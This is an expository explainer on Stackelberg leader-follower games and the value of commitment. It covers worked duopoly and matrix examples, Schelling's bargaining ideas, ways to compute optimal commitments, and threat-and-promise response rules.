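# Stackelberg leadership and commitment as power over a best-responding agent

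## What is a leader–follower game, and what does it mean to commit?

A leader–follower game, or Stackelberg game, is a model in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. One agent, the leader, fixes a course of action and makes it known. The other, the follower, then does whatever is best for itself. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced the idea in 1934 to describe markets with two sellers. Security agencies have since used it to decide where to place guards. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, interprets the training of AI systems on human feedback as a game of this kind, in which the designer who fixes the reward is the leader and the learning process that maximises the reward is the follower.

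The follower keeps every action it had before and chooses among them in its own interest. Yet by committing first, the leader can get the follower to make a choice it would not have made if both had decided at the same time. That makes the model a candidate for a formal account of power over a decision-maker. Whether it is a good one depends a great deal on what "commit" means.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

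A game consists of players, the actions each can take, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that represents how much the player values the result. In the stag hunt, a standard example, two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. Each gets 4 if both hunt the stag and 3 if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the one hunting the stag gets 1 and the one hunting the hare gets 3.

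A best response is a choice that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what the other does. If a hunter's partner goes for the stag, the hunter does best to join in, for a payoff of 4 rather than 3. If the partner goes for a hare, the hunter does best to hunt a hare too. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player best responds to the others, with nobody committed in advance. In the stag hunt, it is an equilibrium for both hunters to go for the stag, and also for both to hunt hares. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, defends the concept by arguing that if all the players expected a pattern of play that was not a Nash equilibrium, at least one of them would have reason to depart from it, so they could not all go on expecting it.

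A player using a mixed strategy chooses among actions at random, with fixed probabilities. The payoff from a mixed strategy is the average of the actions' payoffs, weighted by those probabilities. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the faces match while the other wins if they differ. A player loses if the opponent predicts their choice, and in the only equilibrium each player shows heads with probability one half.

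None of these definitions specifies who chooses first or who sees what, and commitment depends on both. Game theorists usually write a game in normal form, as a table of strategies and payoffs, and Myerson observes that this tends to suppress questions of timing and information.

### Von Stackelberg's two firms

In the early 1930s, economists had settled theories of monopoly and of markets with many sellers. They still disagreed about everything in between, as von Stackelberg noted in *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2011), the English edition of his 1934 book. The simplest such case is a duopoly, a market with two sellers.

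In a simple example, two firms sell the same good, which costs nothing to produce. The price is 120 minus their total output, so if the firms produce q₁ and q₂, firm 1 earns q₁ × (120 − q₁ − q₂) and firm 2 earns q₂ × (120 − q₁ − q₂).

Suppose first that the firms choose their outputs at the same time, so neither sees the other's choice. Antoine Augustin Cournot, a French mathematician and economist, analysed this case in 1838. Given q₁, firm 2 maximises its profit, q₂ × (120 − q₁ − q₂). The two factors add up to 120 − q₁, and a product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal, so firm 2's best response is q₂ = (120 − q₁)/2. By the same reasoning, firm 1's is q₁ = (120 − q₂)/2. Both equations hold only when each firm produces 40. The price is then 120 − 80 = 40, and each firm earns 1,600.

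Now firm 1 fixes its output first, and firm 2 sees that output before choosing its own. We can solve this game by backward induction, which means starting with the last decision and working back.

1. Firm 2 will see q₁ and produce (120 − q₁)/2, as before.
2. Firm 1 can work this out in advance. It knows that if it produces q₁, total output will be q₁ + (120 − q₁)/2, which is 60 + q₁/2, and the price will be 60 − q₁/2.
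3. Firm 1's profit is therefore q₁ × (60 − q₁/2), or half of q₁ × (120 − q₁). This is largest at q₁ = 60.
4. Firm 2 sees 60 and produces 30. The price is 30. Firm 1 earns 1,800 and firm 2 earns 900.

Firm 1 gains 200 by committing. The value of commitment is this difference between the leader's payoff with commitment and its payoff in the simultaneous game. Firm 2 loses 700, and the firms' combined profit falls from 3,200 to 2,700, while buyers get more of the good at a lower price. Firm 2 earns less than in the simultaneous game even though it now knows Firm 1's output before choosing its own. It would earn more if it could visibly make itself unable to observe that output.

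The word "follower" comes partly from translation. Von Stackelberg often used the German verb *sich richten* for a firm's stance toward its rival. The economist Wassily Leontief, reviewing the book soon after it appeared, translated the verb as "to follow", but the translators of the 2011 edition preferred the more literal "to orientate oneself". The literal version suits the example well because firm 2 takes firm 1's 60 units as given and chooses its most profitable output for the rest of the market, rather than copying or obeying firm 1. Eric Maskin, an economist quoted by the book's publisher, points out that the model anticipated by many years subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires strategies to remain best responses from every point in the game onwards.

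### What "moving first" requires

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) explicitly requires that the leader be unable to backtrack and that the follower see the commitment before choosing. The backward reasoning also requires that the leader know how the follower will respond. The duopoly shows how much each of these three requirements matters.

The leader's choice has to be irrevocable because the leader will want to change it. Once firm 2 has settled on 30, firm 1's best response is 45, not 60. Cutting back would raise the price to 45 and firm 1's profit to 2,025. If firm 2 knows that firm 1 can still cut back, it has no reason to treat 60 as fixed. Worse for firm 1, if firm 2's output is final and visible while firm 1's is still open, firm 2 becomes the leader and should produce 60.

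The follower has to observe the leader's choice because an unseen output cannot affect what the follower does. Suppose firm 1 produces 60, but firm 2 doesn't see this and produces 40, as it would in the simultaneous game. The price drops to 20 and firm 1 earns 1,200, less than if it had not tried to lead.

A leader that misjudges the follower suffers the same loss. If firm 2 sees firm 1 choose 60 and produces 40 anyway, from stubbornness or because its costs and aims are not what firm 1 supposed, firm 1 again earns 1,200. To calculate its best choice, the leader needs to know how the follower would respond to each choice it could make, which in practice means knowing the follower's payoffs and trusting the follower to act on them. Weaker assumptions about what each side knows lead to different games.

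Being earlier in time secures none of this. A firm that sets its output on Monday and keeps it secret is, for strategic purposes, choosing at the same moment as a rival that decides on Tuesday. A firm that announces its output on Monday and can change it on Wednesday has only made a remark. Conitzer makes this point with a small game in which the leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's:

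| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up gives the leader 1 more than Down in either column. In the simultaneous game, the leader therefore plays Up, the follower plays Left, and each gets 1. If the leader can bind itself to Down, the follower prefers Right and the leader gets 2. Just saying "Down" doesn't help the leader, because the follower can see that the leader would still gain 1 by switching to Up, and so plays Left.

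An agent can act last and still lead if it committed beforehand to what it would do and the other agent knew about the commitment.

### Schelling on binding oneself

The American economist Thomas Schelling made commitment a subject in its own right. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, and that he kept seeing examples of it during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

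Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, studied haggling. When one seller and one buyer negotiate, there is usually a range of prices that would leave both better off than no sale. Each would accept their worst price in the range rather than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other, so reasoning about who will give way never reaches a conclusion. Schelling looked for the answer in tactics, particularly in deliberately and irreversibly giving up one's own freedom of choice. His central claim was that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

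He illustrated it with a house that is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who would like to pay $16,000. The buyer can say that he will go no higher, but this is false, and the seller may well suspect it. Suppose instead that he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away, and he can show the seller why. If the seller prefers $16,000 to no sale, the house sells for $16,000. The buyer gains by making higher prices worse for himself, because the seller can no longer expect him to accept them.

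Schelling himself identified a weakness in the bet. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, warning that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. Such a contract shifts the negotiation to the third party, and it binds the buyer only to the extent that the third party is hard to reach or has no motive to give in.

Less artificial devices work on the same principle. Union officials who expect an offer of $1.60 an hour may persuade their members that anything much below $2 would prove the negotiators incompetent. The officials then could not accept much less than $2 even if they wished to. Similarly, a government whose legislature has fixed its position by law, and will not reconvene in time to change it, can hold out where a government free to negotiate would be expected to concede. In these cases the bargainer with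 less authority gets better terms. Schelling cautioned that it is seldom clear even to the parties how firm a commitment is, that the means of making one are not equally available to both sides, and that a bargainer may prevent any deal by binding itself to a position the other side cannot accept.

He also showed why a race to commit first can end badly. In a society where the words "cross my heart" make any offer final, a buyer or seller bargaining face to face wins by saying them first. But if they bargain by letter, and an offer binds its author on signature but reaches the other only on delivery, each may sign before hearing from the other. Both are then stuck with incompatible demands and there is no sale, even if one signed days earlier. Similarly, if the two firms in the duopoly each bind themselves to 60, unaware of the other's decision, the price falls to zero and both earn nothing.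 A bargainer whom messages cannot reach, and who is known to be out of reach, may therefore have the advantage, since nobody else's commitment can deter his own.

In the 1980 edition of *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), Schelling treated the power to commit as equivalent to having the first move. The player who commits first wins, but the rules do not award victory for being first, as they do in a foot race. The outcome still depends on the second player, whom the first cannot directly control, and the commitment works only by changing what the second player expects. A threat or a promise goes further and fixes how the first player will react to each thing the second might do. Myerson reports that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who later did much to make Nash equilibrium the field's standard tool, credited Schelling with first pointing out how much depends on whether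 players can make firm commitments.

### Seeing the policy and seeing the action

In the duopoly, the leader's policy is a single output level, so a follower who sees the policy also sees the action. A leader can instead commit to a mixed strategy, telling the follower the probabilities but not the action it draws from them. *Commitment with Signaling under Double-sided Information Asymmetry* (2022) describes the standard model as one in which the follower responds to the mixed strategy and the leader's actual action is effectively hidden.

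In rock-paper-scissors, a player who commits to Rock and tells the opponent will lose, but a player who commits to choosing each move with probability one third loses nothing by announcing it. More generally, the best mixed commitment never leaves a leader worse off than equilibrium play, at least if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor.

In Conitzer's two-by-two game, the leader does better by committing to a mixture than to a single action. If the leader commits to Up with probability p and Down otherwise, the follower's expected payoff is p from Left and 1 − p from Right, so the follower prefers Right whenever p is below one half. When the follower plays Right, the leader's expected payoff is 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. This is 2.49 at p = 0.49, and the leader can get as close to 2.5 as it likes by moving p toward one half, while the best commitment to a single action yields 2.

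The leader does worse by tossing a coin to decide which row to commit to and then showing the follower the result. The follower would see Up and Down equally often, playing Left after Up, which gives the leader 1, and Right after Down, which gives the leader 2. The leader's average is 1.5, less than the 2 from committing to Down. The leader gets the extra half point above 2 only if the follower knows the odds but not the outcome.

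A mixed commitment is harder to establish than a commitment to a single action. Once the follower has chosen Right, the leader would rather play Up every time, and a single observed Up is consistent with the leader having flipped a coin as promised. The follower needs other evidence of the odds, such as a long record of past play or a randomising device it can inspect. Without such evidence, the leader loses the advantage of committing, and Garrido-Merchán concludes that a leader whose policy the follower cannot observe is not a leader.

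### The formal definition

The definition in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) is the usual one. Write x for a mixed strategy of the leader, j for an action of the follower, and u_L(x, j) and u_F(x, j) for their expected payoffs. Let BR(x) be the set of the follower's best responses to x, that is, the actions j for which u_F(x, j) is as large as possible. A pair (x\*, j\*) is a Stackelberg equilibrium if

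- j\* belongs to BR(x\*), and
- u_L(x\*, j\*) ≥ u_L(x, j) for every x and every j in BR(x).

When the follower has several best responses, this definition assumes it chooses the one the leader prefers, which is why the concept's full name is strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

Conitzer describes a way of finding the equilibrium that follows the definition closely. For each follower action, we find the leader's best mixture among those that make that action a best response, then choose the mixture that gives the leader the highest payoff. In the two-by-two game, Left is a best response when p is at least ½, and the leader's highest payoff from Left is 1, at p = 1. Right is a best response when p is at most ½, and the leader's highest payoff from Right is 2.5, at p = ½. In equilibrium, the leader therefore mixes Up and Down evenly, and the follower plays Right.

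We can also treat this as an ordinary game with an extra opening move, in which the leader picks a mixture and the follower replies. Conitzer accepts this description as correct but finds it awkward, because the opening move then has infinitely many options and the simple procedure just given is hard to see in it. Under either description, only the follower has to best respond. A Nash equilibrium would also require x\* to be the leader's best response to j\*. It is not in either worked example, since the first firm would rather produce 45 than 60 against an output of 30, and the row player would rather play Up every time against Right.

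## How much can a leader gain by committing?

In the game below, the leader picks a row, T or B, and the follower picks a column, L or R. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first, then the follower's. This is Conitzer's two-by-two game with 1 added to every leader payoff, which doesn't change either player's preferences.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

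As before, the leader plays T and the follower plays L when they choose at the same time, and the leader can get the follower to play R by committing to B or to an even mix of the rows. The payoffs below assume that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour.

| | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Value of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous choice | 2 | 1 | |
| Leader commits to B | 3 | 1 | 1 |
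| Leader commits to an even mix | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The leader gains by changing the follower's behaviour. The follower's move from L to R adds 2 to the leader's payoff in either row, but to bring it about the leader has to play B some of the time, and it loses 1 whenever it plays B. Committing to B outright gains 2 and loses 1. The even mix also gains 2 but loses only 1/2 on average, because the leader plays B only half the time. That is just often enough to make R as good for the follower as L, and with any less B the follower would go back to L.

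The follower gets the same payoff when the leader commits to B as in the simultaneous game, but only half as much when the leader commits to the mix. A leader who could commit to a separate reply to each column could get more than 3.5.

### Computing the best commitment

Conitzer and Sandholm (2006), in *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to*, gave a method for finding the leader's best strategy to commit to when there is one follower and any number of actions. The method uses linear programmes, which maximise a weighted sum of variables while keeping other weighted sums within limits. Computers solve these quickly even with thousands of variables.

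The method takes the follower's actions one at a time, in the way Conitzer describes. Write xᵢ for the probability the leader puts on its action i. For each follower action j, the programme is to

- maximise Σᵢ xᵢ u_L(i, j), the leader's expected payoff when the follower plays j,
- subject to Σᵢ xᵢ u_F(i, j) ≥ Σᵢ xᵢ u_F(i, k) for every other follower action k, which makes j a best response,
- with every xᵢ at least 0 and all of them adding up to 1.

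If no mixture makes j a best response, that programme has no solution and the leader ignores it. The leader chooses the one with the highest value from the rest.

In the two-by-two game, let p be the probability of T. The programme for L reaches its maximum value of 2 at p = 1. The programme for R maximises 3 + p with p at most ½, so it reaches its maximum value of 3.5 at p = ½. Since 3.5 is greater than 2, the leader commits to p = ½.

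Fixing the follower's action makes the problem easy, because only the leader's probabilities remain unknown. Finding a Nash equilibrium requires finding two strategies that are best responses to each other, and no known algorithm does this in general in time polynomial in the size of the game. As far as anyone knows, the leader's problem is therefore easier than finding an equilibrium of the same game.

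This advantage disappears when the follower may be one of several types with different payoffs and the leader cannot tell which. Suppose a second type of follower gets 3 from TL, 1 from BR and 0 from the other two cells. It plays R only if p is at most ¼, while the original type does so up to ½. If the leader chooses p = ¼, both types play R and the leader gets 3.25. If it chooses p = ½, it gets 3.5 from the original type but only 1.5 from the second. The first option is better if the chance of meeting the second type is above one in eight.

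To be sure of finding the best mixture, the leader would have to consider every combination of the types' responses and solve a linear programme for each. Two types with two actions each make four combinations, but ten types with three actions each make 59,049. Conitzer and Sandholm showed that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for many other problems that computer scientists believe have none. Letchford (2013) found in *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games* that even a good approximation is hard to compute in many cases with several types.

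Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, study leaders that can commit to a strategy and also promise payments that depend on the outcome.

### Why the leader does at least as well as in equilibrium

The two-by-two game has a single equilibrium, so it is clear what the leader would get without commitment. Many games have several equilibria. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) shows that even in these games, a leader that can commit to mixed strategies against one follower does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, provided the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour.

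To see why, take any Nash equilibrium and suppose the leader commits to the mixture it plays there. Every column the follower uses in that equilibrium is a best response to this mixture, since otherwise the follower would stop using it. The leader's equilibrium payoff is an average over those columns, so at least one gives the leader that much or more. The follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, so it will play such a column. Another commitment may give the leader an even higher payoff.

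Von Stengel and Zamir's theorem also covers correlated equilibria, in which a mediator draws a row and a column together from a known distribution and privately tells each player its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if each player does best to follow this advice, given that the other will. Players can sometimes do better this way than in any Nash equilibrium. For instance, two drivers at a crossing both gain from a traffic light that shows one driver red and the other green.

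The leader does not need the mediator. When the mediator advises the follower to play column j, the follower can work out how likely each row is, given that advice. The follower obeys only if j is a best response to those probabilities, so the leader can commit to the same probabilities and get the follower to play j. The leader's payoff in the correlated equilibrium is an average over the columns the mediator might recommend, so by choosing the column with the highest payoff for itself, the leader gets at least that average.

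The assumption about ties usually matters little. As in Conitzer's game, the leader can usually make the desired column strictly best for the follower by changing its mixture slightly, which barely lowers the leader's payoff. The leader then no longer relies on the follower to break ties in its favor.

Sometimes no such change exists. If the follower in the two-by-two game got 0 in every cell, then after T it might play L, which gives the leader 2, or R, which gives the leader 4. The leader can't influence this choice, because the follower is indifferent whatever the leader commits to. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, restate von Stengel and Zamir's result that the leader's possible payoffs in such cases form a range. The bottom of the range is at least the leader's lowest Nash payoff, and the top is at least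 its highest Nash payoff.

The theorem also requires that there be only one follower. Von Stengel and Zamir report that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players. Two followers respond to each other as well as to the leader. Once the leader has committed, the followers may have several equilibria between themselves, and a small adjustment by the leader won't necessarily move them from one to another.

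### Games where commitment gives a strict gain

The theorem allows the gain to be zero, but Leonardos and Melolidakis identify a large class of games in which it is positive. Suppose a game has no ties of the kind just described and has a Nash equilibrium in which both players use all their actions with positive probability. Then the leader can get strictly more than its equilibrium payoff by committing, unless its equilibrium strategy is also a maximin strategy, meaning one that maximizes the payoff it can guarantee whatever the other player does.

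In the following game, the leader wants to match the follower (T with L, or B with R), and the follower wants to avoid a match.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **B** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, the leader plays each row half the time, which leaves the follower indifferent between the columns. The follower plays L one time in five, because at that rate T and B both give the leader 0.8. If the leader instead commits to playing T with probability 0.49, the follower strictly prefers L, and the leader gets 4 × 0.49 = 1.96.

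Committing more than doubles the leader's payoff, even though its own behaviour hardly changes, from 50% to 49%. In the simultaneous game, the follower has to play L rarely, or the leader would switch to T every time. A committed leader cannot switch, so the follower can safely play L every time. The follower's payoff also rises slightly, from 0.5 to 0.51.

The general argument is similar. In such an equilibrium, the follower is indifferent among all its columns. If some columns are better for the leader than others, the best one gives the leader more than its average payoff in equilibrium, and the leader can make the follower choose that column by slightly changing its own mixture. If all the columns are equally good for the leader, its equilibrium strategy guarantees it the equilibrium payoff whatever the follower does, so that strategy is maximin.

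A second result by Leonardos and Melolidakis explains why the even mix beats B in the first game. Suppose the leader's best commitment is a single row, and the follower has just one best response to it. Small changes in the leader's mixture won't alter that response. If some other row did better against it, the leader could gain by mixing in a little of that row, and the original commitment would not be the best. The row must therefore be a best response to the follower's column, and the two form a Nash equilibrium. So if commitment can beat every Nash equilibrium, the best commitment is mixed. B against R is not an equilibrium, because the leader would rather play T, so the leader gains by mixing in some T.

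### When interests are strictly opposed

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses, so the follower's best response to any commitment is the one that hurts the leader most. The leader therefore does best by committing to its maximin strategy. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that this gives the leader exactly its equilibrium payoff, so it gains nothing by committing to a mixed strategy.

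Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used leader–follower games to explain this in their founding book on game theory. Leonardos and Melolidakis recount that the book sets up two auxiliary games. In one, the first player chooses a mixed strategy, and the second chooses after seeing that strategy but not the action drawn from it. In the other, the order is reversed. The player who moves second knows the other's strategy and so has an ordinary maximisation problem, which makes it clear in each game what playing well means. The minimax theorem shows that the two games have the same value, so the order of moves makes no difference.

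Committing to a single action can be much worse than not committing. In matching pennies, a player who has to announce heads or tails always loses, whereas equilibrium play breaks even on average. In zero-sum games, a leader that plays its maximin strategy neither gains nor loses by announcing the probabilities it uses, but it can lose a lot by revealing which action it will take.

Commitment can be worthless even when the players' interests are not exactly opposed. Leonardos and Melolidakis show that the maximin payoff still equals the best commitment payoff in weakly unilaterally competitive games, where a player who raises its own payoff by changing strategy never raises the other's. But the equality fails for several other proposed generalisations of zero-sum games, so a leader can sometimes gain by committing even in games that look like pure conflict.

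### When it is better to follow

The leader never does worse than in equilibrium. When von Stackelberg's two firms chose outputs, both had reason to want to lead, because the leader earned 1,800 and the follower 900, while each would have earned 1,600 without commitment. That changes if the firms choose prices instead.

Suppose the firms sell similar goods that cost nothing to make. Each sells 40 units, minus one for every dollar of its own price, plus one for every dollar of its rival's. At prices p₁ and p₂, firm 1 earns p₁ × (40 − p₁ + p₂). By the same reasoning as in the output game, its best response is p₁ = (40 + p₂)/2, and firm 2's is p₂ = (40 + p₁)/2. If they choose at the same time, each charges $40, sells 40 units and earns $1,600.

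If firm 1 commits first, it knows that firm 2 will charge 20 + p₁/2. Firm 1's profit is then p₁ × (60 − p₁/2), the same expression as in the output game, and it is again largest at 60. Firm 2 responds by charging 50. Firm 1 sells 30 units and earns 1,800, while firm 2 sells 50 units and earns 2,500.

The leader gains 200 by committing in both games. In the price game, however, by committing to a high price, the leader lets the follower charge more while still undercutting it. Both firms do better than under simultaneous choice, but each would rather go second. *First Mover and Second Mover Advantages* (Gal-Or, 1985) traced the difference between the games to how each firm best responds to the other's choice. When two identical firms choose in sequence, the first earns more than the second if a higher choice by one leads the other to choose lower, as with outputs, and less if it leads the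 other to choose higher, as with prices.

The value of commitment compares the leader's payoff from committing with its own payoff in the simultaneous game, not with the follower's payoff. It can be positive even when the leader earns less than the follower.

This raises the question of who would lead if the players could decide. Leonardos and Melolidakis describe a model by Hamilton and Slutsky (1993) that adds an earlier stage in which the players settle the order of moves. Van Damme and Hurkens (1996) used it to show that an equilibrium in mixed strategies survives this extra stage only if neither player has an incentive to move first. Leonardos and Melolidakis doubt that adding another game with its own rules answers the question, which they consider open.

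### How large the gain can be

Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer (2014) used three ratios to measure the benefit of commitment across whole classes of games. The value of pure commitment is the leader's payoff when it commits to a single action divided by its payoff without commitment. The value of mixed commitment is the same ratio when the leader can also commit to a mixture of actions. The third ratio divides the payoff from the best mixed commitment by the payoff from the best pure one. Letchford illustrates them with a game in which the leader gets 1 without commitment, 2 with a pure commitment and 2.5 with a mixed one, so the ratios are 2, 2.5 and 1.25.

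These are the leader's payoffs in Conitzer's version of the two-by-two game. Adding 1 to each changes the ratios to 1.5, 1.75 and about 1.17, although it gives neither player a reason to act differently. The differences, 1 and 1.5, stay the same. A ratio is meaningful only if there is a natural zero, such as no profit or no travel time. Even then, it can be very large simply because the payoff without commitment is close to zero.

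Letchford's most dramatic result is that all three ratios can be arbitrarily large, even in two-by-two games. In one example, the follower's payoffs are the same as in the first game, and the leader gets 0.01 from TL, 1 from TR, 0 from BL and 0.99 from BR. Without commitment, the players end up at TL and the leader gets 0.01. By committing to B, the leader gets 0.99, which is 99 times as much, and moving the 0.01 toward zero makes the ratio as large as one likes. The difference is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1 possible when the leader's payoffs run from 0 to 1, so the gain is large by either measure.

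Randomising can account for nearly all of the gain. If the leader gets 0.02 from BR instead of 0.99, committing to B gives it only 0.02, while committing to an even mix gives it 0.51. Letchford found that the ratios are also unlimited in three-by-three games that treat both players alike, in games where players move in turn and see every earlier move, and in a simple security game where a defender guards one target and an attacker chooses which target to attack.

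#### Shared roads

In one class of games that Letchford studied, each player has to get from one place to another over a network of roads, and the cost of using a road is proportional to the number of players on it. With n players, commitment can cut the leader's cost by a factor of up to n.

Committing can reduce the leader's cost by at most a factor of n. Alone on the network, the leader would take its lowest-cost route. At worst, the other n − 1 players all use every road on that route, which multiplies its cost by n. So the leader's cost is never more than n times its cost alone, and no commitment can bring it below its cost alone.

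Letchford's two-player example comes close to this limit. Both players are heading for the same destination, and the last road on the leader's route costs each player 1 for every player using it. The follower can take a route that shares this road with the leader, at a total cost of 4.1, or a direct road that costs 4.15. In the simultaneous game, the follower shares the road and the leader's cost is 2.1. If the leader instead commits to a slight detour over a side road that the follower's shared route also uses, the shared route costs the follower 4.2, so the follower takes the direct road. The leader's cost falls to 1.2, including the detour.

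The leader saves 0.9, while the follower's cost rises by only 0.05. The amounts differ so much because the follower was almost indifferent between its routes and so was easy to move, but its choice mattered a great deal to the leader. Reducing the side roads' costs further can bring the saving arbitrarily close to half the leader's original cost.

#### The Traveler's Dilemma

Commitment can also bring large gains to both sides. In the Traveler's Dilemma, an airline has lost identical items belonging to two passengers and asks each to claim a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If the claims match, each passenger gets that amount. Otherwise, the airline pays both the lower claim, plus $2 for whoever claimed less and minus $2 for whoever claimed more. If one passenger claims more than $2, the other earns the most by claiming $1 less, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim $2.

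If one passenger commits to claiming 100, the other's best response is to claim 99, which gives the leader $97 and the follower $101. The linear programmes yield a slightly better commitment, which is to claim 97, 99 or 100 with probability one third each. Claiming 99 is still one of the follower's best responses, and it gives both passengers an expected payoff of about $98.33.

Leonardos and Melolidakis report that the best commitment in this game gives leader and follower the same payoff, and that the result is close to both the best outcome the two could reach together and how people play in experiments. They regard it as a more acceptable solution than the equilibrium. The match with experiments is a reason not to use the Nash payoff as the baseline. If people without commitment already claim close to 100, being able to commit is worth much less to them than the $96 the theory implies.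 The match doesn't show that participants reason as leaders, since they choose at the same time and nobody commits.

#### Games drawn at random

Because the extreme cases were constructed to show what is possible, Letchford and colleagues also averaged the benefit of commitment over games with randomly drawn payoffs. For two-by-two games, one can work out by hand how often commitment helps. Suppose all eight payoffs are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The games then fall into four groups.

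- In half of them, the follower has the same best column whatever the leader does. Commitment gains nothing, because there is no response to change.
- In a quarter, the follower's best column depends on the row, but one row is always better for the leader. The first game in this chapter of the theory, with its payoffs of 2, 3 and 3.5, belongs here. If p is the largest probability of the better row that still brings the follower to the other column, the chance that the leader gains is (1 + p + p²)/6, which averages about 30%.
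- In an eighth, both players want to coordinate, as in the stag hunt. Commitment lets the leader choose between two equilibria, which is valuable if they would otherwise have ended up in the worse one, but it gives the leader no more than the better one.
- In the last eighth, one player wants to match and the other wants to avoid it. The only equilibrium is mixed, and commitment strictly improves on it in all but a negligible share of cases, as Leonardos and Melolidakis's result implies.

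Overall, the best mixed commitment beats the leader's best equilibrium in about one game in five, and committing to a single row beats it in one game in twelve.

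## What more can a leader gain from threats, promises and other response rules?

A leader that commits to a single action or mixture plays it whatever the follower does. It can often do better with a response rule, which specifies a reply to each choice the follower might make. Averboukh (2014), in *Inverse Stackelberg Solutions for Games with Many Followers*, calls a game with such a rule an inverse Stackelberg game. It is also called a reverse Stackelberg game, and the rule an incentive strategy.

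1. The leader binds itself to the rule and makes it known.
2. The follower acts.
3. The leader sees what the follower did and carries out the rule.

The leader therefore commits to a rule first and acts on it after the follower has chosen. *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part I* (Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn, 2012) gives road tolls and electricity prices as uses of the model. For instance, a road authority can publish a toll for each route, let drivers choose, and then charge each driver for the route they took.

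In von Stackelberg's two-firm example, firm 1 can earn more by committing to a response rule than by fixing its output in advance. Suppose it commits to producing 60 units if firm 2 produces nothing and 120 if firm 2 produces anything. An output of 120 drives the price to zero, so firm 2 cannot make a profit and has no reason to produce. If firm 2 stays out, firm 1 sells 60 units at a price of 60 and earns 3,600, which is a monopolist's profit and twice what it earned with a fixed output.

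Firm 1 needs a very strong commitment for this, because if firm 2 produced 40 anyway, firm 1 would earn 1,600 by also producing 40 but nothing by flooding the market.

### A rule for the two-by-two game

In the two-by-two game, the leader gets 2 at TL, 4 at TR, 1 at BL and 3 at BR, while the follower gets 1 at TL and BR and 0 at TR and BL. The leader's best mixture, half T and half B, gives the leader 3.5 and the follower 0.5.

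Suppose the leader instead commits to playing B after L, and to playing T with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01 after R. The follower gets 0 from L and 0.01 from R, so it plays R, and the leader gets 3.99. By reducing the chance of B after R, the leader can get as close to 4 as it likes, while the follower's payoff shrinks toward 0.

A mixture can't achieve this because the leader plays the same mixture whichever column the follower chooses. The leader wants to play T against R, but the more often it plays T, the more the follower gains from L. With a rule, the leader can play T after R without also playing it after L.

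### The limit on what a leader can take

Averboukh proves how far a leader can go with such rules. For each of the follower's actions j, find the reply that hurts the follower most. The follower can always choose the action for which this worst reply is least bad, which guarantees it

V = max over j of (min over i of u_F(i, j)),

where i is the leader's action. No rule can leave the follower with less than V.

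A leader can also bring about any outcome that gives the follower V or more. To get the outcome where the follower plays j\* and the leader plays i\*, the leader commits to reply to j\* with i\*, and to any other action with whichever reply hurts the follower most. The follower then gets at most V by choosing another action, so j\* is a best response. To find its best rule, the leader picks the outcome it likes most among those that give the follower at least V.

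In the two-by-two game, both columns contain a 0 for the follower, so V is 0. The leader can bring about any of the four cells and chooses TR. The tiny chance of B in the rule above makes the follower prefer to comply, when it would otherwise be indifferent.

The follower does better than this in the simultaneous game. It can guarantee itself an average of ½ by tossing a coin between L and R, because the leader has to choose a row without seeing how the coin landed. It also got ½ when the leader committed to the even mix, and no other mixture would have given it less. Tossing a coin no longer helps once the leader can see the column before replying, because the follower could secure that ½ only while its choice was hidden.

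A leader that can commit to rules never does worse than one that can commit only to actions, since a fixed action is a rule that ignores what the follower does. Averboukh gives an example in which the leader does strictly better, even though the follower can guarantee itself the same payoff whoever moves last. Leader and follower each pick a number from −1 to 1. The follower's payoff is the sum of the two numbers, and the leader's is its own number minus the follower's. If the leader fixes its number, the follower picks 1 regardless, so the leader picks 1 and gets 0, while the follower gets 2. The leader can instead commit to picking 1 if the follower picks −1, and −1 otherwise. The follower then gets 0 by picking −1 or 1, and less by picking anything else. If it breaks the tie in the leader's favour by picking −1, the leader gets 2.

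The leader has to observe the follower's action and know which replies hurt the follower to construct these rules. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) studies a leader that designs incentives without knowing the followers' payoffs.

### Threats and promises

A threat commits the leader to a reply that harms the follower, and a promise commits it to one that benefits the follower. Both need commitment when the leader would prefer to reply differently once the follower has acted. In the rule for the two-by-two game, playing B after L is a threat, because the leader would rather play T, and the small chance of playing B after R is a promise.

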